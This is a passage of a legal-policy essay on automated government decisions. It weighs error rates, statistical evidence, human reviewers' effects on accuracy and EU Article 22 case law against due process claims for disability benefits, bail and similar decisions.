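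Reversal rates can also overstate error. Claimants could add evidence at every stage, and about 30% to 40% of appealed cases in fiscal 1973 involved a fresh medical examination, so some claimants may have won because their evidence had improved. Powell gave this as a reason for caution, and wrote that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of a procedure's fairness. Caution is even more warranted when an agency refuses claims without giving reasons. Claimants who don't know why they lost will seldom appeal, so the agency could report very few reversals even if its software made many errors.

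Powell also wrote that due process rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." An error rate across a group of cases is therefore proper evidence about which procedure an agency should use. It is a separate question whether that rate is also a reason to refuse one particular woman, and philosophers have debated this mostly with examples from private lawsuits.

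### The gatecrashers

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets, and nobody can testify about who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. But if the organisers can win against him, they can win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

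Cohen thought this plainly unjust, and a lower error rate does not remove the problem. If 990 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence, a court that ruled against every spectator would be right 99% of the time. The man could still object that the court had learned nothing about him except that he was sitting there.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that such evidence lacks a suitable causal link to the fact in dispute. If a guard testifies that he saw the man on the fence, the man's climbing caused the testimony. Evidence can also have the right link if it helped cause the fact, or if both have a common cause. The number of other people who climbed has none of these links to what the man did.

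Whether software meets Thomson's demand depends on the evidence it uses. A doctor's description of an X-ray meets it because a damaged spine causes the marks the doctor describes. A work history can count too, since twenty years of heavy lifting may have caused the damage. But if the software lowers a woman's score because few people in her postcode qualify, it judges her by a group statistic, like the man at the rodeo. A program can use all three kinds of evidence at once, and its error rate will not show how much each contributed to her refusal.

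David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), which is whether the evidence is sensitive. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. If the man had paid, the guard would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the organisers' count would have been almost the same. The program that refuses everybody fails this test even more clearly. If 4% of applicants qualify, it decides 96% of cases correctly, but it would have refused each applicant whether or not they were disabled.

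Changing one fact in a file and rerunning the software shows only whether the software responds to what is in the file. If no doctor asked a woman how long she could stand, her file would look the same whether the answer was ten minutes or three hours. Neither a program nor an official could take into account how long she can stand when deciding from that file. The remedy is to ask her, so the case for a hearing is stronger than the overall error rate would suggest.

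Enoch and his co-authors think the law should value sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. Someone who will be held liable because most of the crowd didn't pay has no reason to pay at the gate. This explains why insensitive evidence is so objectionable when the government punishes people. For example, Michigan's software accused some people of fraud because they had missed its questionnaire, and being honest did little to protect them. The explanation is weaker for disability claims, since few people choose whether to become disabled.

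Predictions about the future are harder to fit into either account. A future crime cannot cause a risk score, so the two can be linked only by a common cause, such as a drinking habit that led to past offences and may lead to new ones. A score that fell when the person stopped drinking could be sensitive to whether he would offend again, but one based mostly on his gender and his age at first arrest would stay the same however much he had changed.

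### The reply that all evidence is general

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defended decisions based on generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). On his view, evidence that looks individual also depends on generalisations. A court believes the guard because people with good eyesight usually recognise what they see in daylight. A doctor who concludes from an X-ray that someone cannot lift 20 pounds relies on what happened to other patients. An official who reads a disability file does the same, usually with fewer cases to draw on than the software has.

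This is a strong reply to the complaint that machines treat people as statistics while officials treat them as individuals. It is weaker against Thomson or Enoch and his co-authors, who can agree that the guard's credibility rests on a generalisation but still point out that his testimony depended on what this man did. Their demand for that kind of link to the individual applies equally to officials. An examiner who refuses a woman because "people from that office always exaggerate" does not meet it, while a program that relies on her own test results may.

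Huq reaches a similar position in discussing whether people have a right to an individualised decision. Such a right rests on the intuition that the state should act against someone only because of her own behaviour or merits. As Cox (2026) recounts in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Huq answers that many human decisions aren't individualised either. He then considers a narrower version of the right, for cases where an official would have evidence about the person and a machine would have only population statistics. He thinks this version might justify resisting some machine decisions where deterrence matters, which fits the argument from incentives. But he doubts that it applies widely, partly because machines probably do have information about the individual.

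### A grid for disability claims

The Supreme Court has already allowed a fixed table to settle part of a disability claim. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. An administrative law judge found that she could still do light work, then used guidelines that the Social Security Administration had adopted in 1978 to decide whether suitable jobs existed. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, explain that these "Grid Rules" combine a claimant's remaining physical capacity, age, education and work experience, and direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". The rules reduced the agency's dependence on job experts and made its decisions more consistent. They classified a 52-year-old with Campbell's background as "not disabled", but would have classified her as "disabled" at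 55.

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a federal appeals court's view that the agency should have named particular jobs Campbell could do, so that she could dispute them. Justice Powell, again writing for the majority, divided the decision into two questions. The first was what Campbell could do, and she was entitled to an individual assessment of that. The second was whether the national economy contained jobs for people with given abilities. It had the same answer for everyone with those abilities, so the agency could answer it once, in a rule. A claimant could also offer evidence that the guidelines did not fit her.

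*Heckler* interpreted the Social Security Act and did not set a constitutional minimum, but it helps distinguish between two uses of software. The ruling supports using a program to look up which jobs exist for people who can stand for three hours. It gives much less support to using one to estimate how long a woman can stand from the records of other women her age, because Campbell was entitled to individual findings on that part of her case. Powell also relied on the agency's having tested the grid's assumptions in a public rulemaking, and patterns that software finds in old files have usually had no such test.

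### Questions without an answer key

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact for the decision to match, such as whether a man paid or how long a woman can stand. Many legal questions are different, such as whether a landlord's delay was "reasonable" or whether four years is a fair sentence. Linna and Linna point out that a judge must decide even when the law is unclear. In such cases, there may be nothing outside the judgement to check it against.

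In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with real judges on such work. They repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal, which Posner and Saran's summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), traces to a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

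Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was also true of law students. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. Posner and Saran rewrote their prompts to make the model act more like the judges, without success. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the judges' results could easily have been different with another group.

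Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case they decided, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, someone gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in an accident, and the question is which jurisdiction's law should apply. The versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing test was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 scored 100%. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

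These results count against the assumption that judges apply plain rules more reliably than machines, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. But a score of 100% requires an answer key. A firm rule about where an accident happened can provide one, while under a flexible standard the key is partly the researchers' own view of what a sensible judge should conclude. GPT-5 also had to agree only with itself to be perfectly consistent, whereas the 61 judges had to agree with each other.

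Whether the judges' sympathy was a mistake depends on the legal question. If an appeal depends only on precedent, the defendant's likeability is irrelevant, and the judges who let it influence them were wrong. In sentencing, the law often lets a judge consider character, so a decision-maker that ignored it would be wrong. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' departures from the law show either their fallibility or their wisdom, and that these may be the same thing. That is too generous to judges who misread the facts.

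Posner doubts that consistency makes a good judge. In his lecture, he said law students are just as rigid and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions but leave out much of what influenced the judges. A test that grades answers against the official reasons will therefore favour the model. Posner said that when a case could go either way, he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". That is a reason to want someone answerable for the decision, and it doesn't depend on accuracy.

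Adam Unikowsky, who argues cases before the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote in two June 2024 essays called *In AI We Trust* that AI could already decide cases correctly. He gave the briefs in the Court's recent cases to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that is now very old, and asked it to rule. It reached the Court's result in 27 of 37 cases. In many of the other ten, Unikowsky found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's.

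The model was wrong 27% of the time if the Supreme Court's rulings are taken as the right answers. If Unikowsky's judgement is the standard instead, it did considerably better and the Court made several mistakes. The experiment shows that the model could write a competent decision from ordinary briefs, but not which standard to use. Hasday notes that Unikowsky left it to law professors to build a benchmark comparing AI with the median judge, but even a very good benchmark would have to start with someone's list of right answers.

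### Deciders who are unsure what they ought to do

Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than finding a benchmark. A judge can know all the facts and still not know what she ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. Cox distinguishes this from disagreement, since a judge sitting alone can have it, and from the engineering problem of making a machine follow instructions, since the judge may not know what instructions to give. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, whose title refers to Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman ability, she worries that engineers will build such a judge without knowing what it should do.

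This directly challenges Coglianese's right to a "better" decision and Huq's right to a well-calibrated one, because both rights depend on our knowing what better is. Cox argues that the obvious response, programming the machine to follow the most plausible theory of what judges should do, is irrational in two ways.

Suppose a judge thinks one theory slightly more likely to be right than its rival. The favoured theory allows a ruling for either side, while the rival allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories therefore allow a ruling for the plaintiff, but a machine that follows only the favoured one might rule for the defendant.

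The other error is to ignore the stakes. Suppose the agency's designers are 90% confident in a strict reading of the rules, under which a woman counts as able to work even if working causes her severe pain. If that reading is right, paying her is a minor mistake. If it is wrong, refusing her is a grave one, say 20 times as bad. Paying her then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, and refusing her has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20, or 2, so a cautious decision-maker would pay. A program that always applies the more likely reading would refuse her and everyone like her. Cox warns that rival theories may not measure mistakes on a common scale, so such calculations are often impossible, and says nobody has solved the general problem.

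Cox's argument is weaker against an agency that builds caution into its rules. American law already does something like this for veterans, who get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against their claims is about even. A language model could also weigh several readings of a statute before deciding. Cox accepts that engineers are developing systems that allow for uncertainty about their goals, and she thinks machines might help judges reason about their own goals. She mainly objects to fixing the goal in advance and applying it everywhere.

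Cox wants to ask how much to decide at once instead of who decides better. A driver is wise to decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because she won't have time to think on the road. Courts, however, may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. The agency's software settles the meaning of "able to work" for 10,000 people at once, but so would a manual that all its officials had to follow. Cox's argument therefore counts against rigid rules as well as rigid software, and *Heckler* shows that the law sometimes prefers a rule.

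Cox also rejects a common argument for human judges, that only they can give reasons that match how they decided. A judge who hedges against her own uncertainty may rule for the plaintiff because of a theory she thinks is probably wrong. Her opinion will usually defend the result without saying so. If Cox is right, even an honest and rational judge often fails to give matching reasons, so requiring them does not favour her over a machine.

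### Where accuracy can be tested

A disability claim contains questions of several kinds, so one error rate cannot be equally meaningful for all of it. Glaze and colleagues set out the five questions that the Social Security Administration asks in order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work?
2. Does she have a severe impairment that will last long enough?
3. Is it as serious as one of roughly 200 listed conditions?
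4. Can she still do her previous work?
5. Can she do any other work that exists in significant numbers?

Pay records can largely answer the first question, and a laboratory result can show whether someone meets a numerical threshold in the list. Decisions on these points are right or wrong regardless of the examiner's opinion, so an audit can count the mistakes. Mistakes in applying "severe" and "significant" are harder to count, because two careful examiners can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the word applies. Glaze and colleagues report that accuracy in this system is hard to verify, that many policies are open to interpretation, and that the rate at which reviewers send cases back depends partly on who the reviewers are. The agency often asks only whether a decision is "legally sufficient", and more than one result can meet that standard in the same case.

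A bail decision requires a testable forecast and a choice that testing cannot settle. In a 2018 study cited by Hasday, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as New York's judges did, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Researchers can check the forecasts against what released defendants do, though not against what jailed defendants would have done. But a court cannot determine from the data whether to use a better forecast to prevent more crime or to free more people, or how likely a crime must be before the state may jail someone who has not been convicted.

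The claimant in the running case can stand for three hours and plainly falls outside the definition, so the 4% figure is at least relevant to whether the software judged her correctly. Another claimant might accept every finding about her physical condition but argue that someone who can stand for three hours only in severe pain is not able to work. If the examiners who audited the software assumed that such a person can work, they marked the refusal of her claim as correct because they had already rejected her argument.

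## Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

A common compromise is to let software decide and have an official check the result. Agencies hope to keep the software's accuracy and gain a person who can catch its mistakes and answer for the decision. But the official can also overturn correct decisions, and if the software is accurate, she will review far more correct decisions than wrong ones.

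### When a second look reduces errors

Let e be the software's error rate, f the share of its errors that a human reviewer fixes, and s the share of its correct decisions that she changes to wrong ones. Her review reduces errors only when

f × e > s × (1 − e)

Suppose she fixes 30% of errors and spoils 3% of correct decisions.

| Error rate before review | Errors in 10,000 claims | Errors she fixes | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
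|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 120 | 288 | 568 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 360 | 264 | 1,104 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. But at a 4% error rate, she sees 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she spoils more decisions than she fixes, even though she rarely spoils a correct one. She breaks even at an error rate of s ÷ (f + s), or about 9%. To help at 4%, she would have to spoil fewer than 1.25% of the correct decisions.

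That is difficult for the agency's staff, who get 12% of claims wrong when they decide alone. If an official's mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the software would be right in about three quarters of the cases where they disagreed. If she always followed her own judgement, the agency would again make 1,200 errors. She should therefore usually defer to the software, unless she has a specific reason to think it missed something.

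An agency can get better results from the same reviewer by choosing which decisions she sees. In an earlier version of the example, 300 of the 400 errors were among the 1,000 claims that the software scored close to the cutoff. If she reviews only those claims, she corrects 90 errors and wrongly changes 21 correct decisions, which leaves 331 errors. This assumes, optimistically, that she is as accurate on borderline claims as on the rest.

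The agency could instead send her only the refusals. In the earlier breakdown, 320 of the software's 6,240 refusals were wrong. She would correct 96 of them, leaving 224, but would also turn about 178 correct refusals into wrongful awards, so total errors would rise from 400 to 482. She could not add any wrongful refusals, because the software has already refused everyone she sees. A court applying the Mathews test weighs wrongful refusals separately from wasted public money, so it could reasonably require this review even though total errors increase. Leaving aside her pay, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does at least about 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongful award.

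### Undue process

Huq borrows the term "undue process" from the legal scholar Adam Samaha to describe procedure that leaves people worse off. He does not claim that courts would recognise a right against it. He argues that a case like Catherine Taylor's, in which a person found the mistake in an automated background check, can mislead us because we notice the error that a human reviewer fixed but not the errors that reviewers would introduce elsewhere.

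Huq's best-known example is federal sentencing. Judges once had to follow official guidelines that set a range for most sentences, and Huq treats these guidelines as a very simple algorithm. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some researchers found that racial disparities grew too. Sentences therefore became less consistent, but we can't tell from this whether they became less accurate, because there is no list of correct sentences to compare them with and the guidelines might have been consistently too harsh. Huq accepts that the old system had faults and that calling a disparity unwarranted requires some view of why we punish. The racial disparities are harder to defend, whatever view of punishment one takes.

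His evidence about probation officers is more useful, because researchers can compare a prediction of reoffending with what the person later did. He cites two studies in which officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate overall. He concludes that human review generally seems to increase net errors.

Huq also considers letting people ask for a human decision only if they lose. He expects money, education and social class to influence who appeals, and he doubts that officials can tell wrongly refused claimants from undeserving ones. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he applies this argument to the grades that exam bodies estimated from data when the pandemic cancelled exams. Wealthier families would be more likely to get a grade raised, whether or not it was wrong.

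The argument is stronger for grades than for disability benefits. University places are limited, so a student whose grade is wrongly raised can take a place from someone else. An undeserved disability award costs taxpayers money but does not usually cause the agency to refuse another claimant. An agency could also avoid much of the inequality by reviewing every refusal instead of waiting for appeals.

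### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the most informative study of overrides, came out after Huq's article. It examined the decisions of about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of the recommendations to release and over half of the recommendations to detain.

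Bail suits this kind of research because the judges had one lawful aim, which was to release most defendants while preventing missed court dates and new arrests. A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but because the court assigned judges more or less at random, they could estimate this from defendants whom other judges had released.

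Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for similar defendants, but made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

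These results support Huq's view of the average reviewer, but they count against a general rule that nobody should override software. An agency could measure its reviewers' results and give the power to override only to those who improve decisions. It would need many cases for each reviewer and a reliable way to tell which decisions were right. Telling whether a decision was right is much harder in disability cases than in bail cases.

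Another limit of the study matters more for due process. The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically included no questions to the defendant. The study therefore tests a quick second reading of a file and offers little evidence about what happens when a reviewer listens. A claimant who explains that she spent her year without work in hospital gives the reviewer a fact that the software never had. Huq's evidence likewise concerns officials who adjusted a sentence or a prediction more than people correcting a false record.

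### When reviewers help

Officials improved on Michigan's unemployment fraud software, largely because the software was so inaccurate. In his Psyche essay, Huq reports that about 85% of the fraud findings the software made alone were false, compared with about 44% when officials worked with it. Ho and colleagues put the software's error rate at 93%. Huq points out that 44% is still not much better than a coin toss. The state also did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the officials may have had easier ones.

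Georgia's parole officers are a less clear-cut example. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released between 2013 and 2015, whom a risk score from 1 to 10 sorted into three levels of supervision. It focused on 8,352 people whose scores fell near a boundary between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Within three years, police rearrested 55% of those supervised more strictly than recommended, 62% of those whose officers followed the score, and 63% of those supervised more lightly. The study used the random assignment of officers to estimate the effects of these overrides, and found that stricter ones reduced reoffending while lighter ones had no clear effect.

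The officers may have recognised risks that the score missed. But closer supervision might have reduced reoffending by the same amount whomever they chose, in which case the study wouldn't show that their judgement helped. To test whether it did, researchers would have to compare the effect of extra supervision on the people officers chose with its effect on people picked at random from those with the same scores.

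The reviewer's information seems to matter in medicine too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests letting people override an algorithm when errors in the data or unusual facts make it unreliable. If limiting overrides to those cases reduced the share of correct decisions the reviewer reverses from 3% to 1%, and she still fixed 30% of the errors, the running case would end with 376 errors instead of 568.

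Reviewers also think about who will get the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows the algorithm expects less blame if the defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon after the vote. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, so accountability to voters led judges to agree with the software more often without making their decisions more accurate.

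Political pressure can also make officials disagree with software in one direction. *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World* (Frankel, 2025) describes immigration officials who overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release people, or altered it to recommend detention more often. Frankel proposes having AI make the first decision as a buffer against political interference. The altered algorithm is a problem for this proposal, because a government that can change the software doesn't need to override it case by case.

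### Policies that assumed review would work

Governments were requiring human oversight well before most of this evidence existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions. Their drafters seldom cited evidence that people could oversee algorithms effectively, and Green found that most research suggested people could not. He worried that nominal oversight would give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems, and that the low-level employees who approved decisions would take the blame for the software's mistakes.

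Green opposed leaving decisions to algorithms alone. He would require an agency to justify the software in writing, show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the software. The later bail study fits his account of the average reviewer, but the top 10% of reviewers are an exception to his pessimism about human oversight. The study also gives agencies a model for the evidence he wanted.

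Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, suggest putting people "alongside the loop". Officials would regularly examine a random sample of the software's decisions instead of approving each one. In the running case, a sample of 500 would contain about 20 errors, and if several had the same cause, the agency could fix it for everyone. This is probably a better use of the officials' time than signing 10,000 decisions, and it keeps them in practice. A claimant outside the sample who was wrongly refused because of a one-off error would still need an appeal.

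### A check that mainly reassures

People tend to regard machine judges as less fair than human ones. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, called this the "human-AI fairness gap". Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, then tested whether a human check would close it. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. When a person was involved, the researchers also varied whether the review was thorough or brief.

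Even when the human reviewer did very little, the review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. In a lecture on the experiments, Hermstrüwer (2026) added that Black participants rated the combined procedure as less fair than White participants did. Average fairness ratings can therefore hide distrust within one group.

Participants judged cases that the researchers described to them. Someone who has just lost her income might look more closely at how long the official spent on her file if the agency told her, but it probably wouldn't. The result suggests that an agency could make its decisions look fair just by having an official sign them, a risk Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". The result also supports Green's fear about false security, at least as far as public opinion is concerned.

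Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision or that they have good reason to accept it, and these experiments measure only the first. When an official signs a decision without reading the file, the signature leads people to accept the decision without giving them good reason to. It may also leave more errors uncorrected, because a claimant who believes an official studied her file may decide that an appeal is hopeless. Courts should therefore give little weight to surveys showing that the public is comfortable with a procedure, unless the people surveyed knew what the reviewer did.

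Agencies have other ways to earn trust. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that sufficiently individual reasons largely closed the gap without a human decision-maker. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, with no evidence that human oversight did. The oversight result is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments, though differences in the kinds of decision or the wording could explain the conflict. Truthful reasons and a real appeal at least give the claimant something she can use, which a human reviewer's signature may not, even if it makes her feel better.

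### Required sign-off in Medicare and arbitration

Medicare is testing mandatory human sign-off in a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states in January 2026 and should run until 2031. Private technology companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should pay for selected services, and licensed clinicians must review the refusals (Mondaq, *WISeR Model Will Test the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Prior Authorization*). This resembles the refusals-only review in the running case. Clinicians who check only refusals can reverse wrongful ones but cannot create new ones.

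If a request is refused before treatment, a doctor or supplier can resubmit it as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025). If they provide the service anyway and Medicare refuses the claim, the ordinary appeals process applies. These protections are useful, but a patient may give up on the treatment first.

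The companies' pay is more worrying. *WISeR Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets a payment for each qualifying refusal, based on what Medicare would normally have spent. In *Schweiker v. McClure*, the Supreme Court accepted private hearing officers partly because the insurers gained nothing by refusing claims. The WISeR companies do gain, like the supplier who earned $12 per refusal in the earlier example. CMS adjusts the payment for quality and pays nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, but a company can still earn money from a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges. If the reviewing clinicians work for the company, they may share its interest in refusing, and a court applying *Tumey* would have to consider that interest however accurate the AI was.

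Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the clinicians' review improves decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records in March 2026 and said little was known about the AI (EFF, 2026). The most useful records would show how often clinicians reject the software's recommendations, how long they spend on each, and how many of their refusals are upheld on appeal.

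The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body to which due process does not ordinarily apply, uses a similar arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that its "AI Arbitrator" handles low-value construction cases argued entirely in documents, if both sides agree to use it. The software assesses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews for accuracy and then issues. The AAA expects cases to take 30–45 days instead of 60–75.

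Parties who suspect that the arbitrator approved the draft without studying it would have trouble proving it, since courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a 2024 dispute, before the new tool existed. A federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding how much of the work an arbitrator may delegate. California's Senate approved a bill in January 2026 that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The ban would be hard to apply to an arbitrator who reads a draft, finds it convincing and signs it.

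### What review could add besides accuracy

On the human-decision view, a reviewer might be worth having even if she adds errors, because the claimant gets someone who can answer for the refusal. In the running case, she raises errors from 400 to 568. At $10,000 each, the 168 extra errors cost $168 a claim, and reading the file costs another $30. Someone who values an answerable decision at more than $198 a claim should prefer her to software alone. Returning the decisions to staff would cost $800 a claim in extra errors, so the reviewer is a much cheaper way to get an answerable decision, provided that she really makes one.

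For her review to count, a human reviewer would have to judge the file herself, preferably before seeing the software's answer, since people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion. She would also have to be available afterwards to answer the claimant's questions. The agency would have to give her enough time and must not reward her for agreeing with the software. Letting her override it only when the data is false or the facts are unusual would probably reduce errors, but it would also limit what she can take responsibility for. If she thinks the software has misread an ordinary medical report but has no power to overrule it, the refusal is not her decision.

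The agency could look more closely at a claim when the reviewer and the software disagree, instead of letting either prevail. Suppose an official with the staff's usual 12% error rate reads all 10,000 files, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. They will agree on a wrong answer in 48 cases and disagree in 1,504. If the agency holds a hearing in each disputed case and decides 90% of them correctly, about 198 errors will remain, half as many as with software alone. At $500 a hearing, the hearings and the reading would cost about $105 a claim and prevent errors worth $202 a claim. In practice the saving would be smaller, because an official and a program that read the same incomplete file will often make the same mistake.

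## Human-decision rules outside the United States

If the claimant in the running case lived in the European Union, her lawyer could first ask whether a person had really taken part in refusing her. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Unless an exception applied, an agency that let software alone refuse her would break the law, even though the refusal was correct.

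### Article 22 and its exceptions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive turned this into a more general right. In its 1992 explanation of the draft directive, the European Commission worried that people would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and abandon their own responsibility. For example, an official might sign a refusal without reading the file.

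Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person explicitly consents.

When an automated decision is necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. An automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent is doubtful when someone needs the money and can get it only from the agency, so in practice the disability agency would need a statute. Once it had one, Article 22 would not require a person to make the first decision.

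Accuracy is not one of the exceptions. Under the regulation's preamble, organisations should use sound statistical methods and keep errors low, but they must also qualify for an exception. The agency's 4% error rate could not replace the missing statute. The agency could, however, use the figure to persuade legislators to pass one, so accuracy would be debated mostly in the legislature rather than in court.

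### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy a score from one company and have their own staff act on it, which raised the question of who, if anyone, had made an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

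A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score, and the lender usually could not have explained it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court then returned the case to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exception.

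The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end. But the Court did not say how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly", and how often officials agree with the software does not show how much they rely on it. With the error rates in the running case, an official who never saw the software's answers would still agree with them about 85% of the time if her mistakes were unrelated to the software's. Better evidence would be whether officials read the file before seeing the software's answer, how long they spent on it, and whether they noticed mistakes that testers had planted.

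### An explanation of the procedure actually used

The Court's next important case had much lower stakes. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her "understand and challenge the automated decision" (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the authority or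 court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

This ruling addresses the problem of invented reasons more clearly than American law does. An agency could not let an opaque program decide and then have a language model write a plausible letter, because the letter would not describe the procedure the agency actually used. The ruling also differs from the Houston case about secret teacher scores, where the judge accepted that the teachers could not force the supplier to reveal its method.

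Neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet could win by proving that its scores predicted payment well. The Austrian customer could not tell from good predictions whether the company had the right data about her. Her right to an explanation fits the contestability view, whereas the prohibition in SCHUFA is closer to the human-decision view.

### Reviewers in name only

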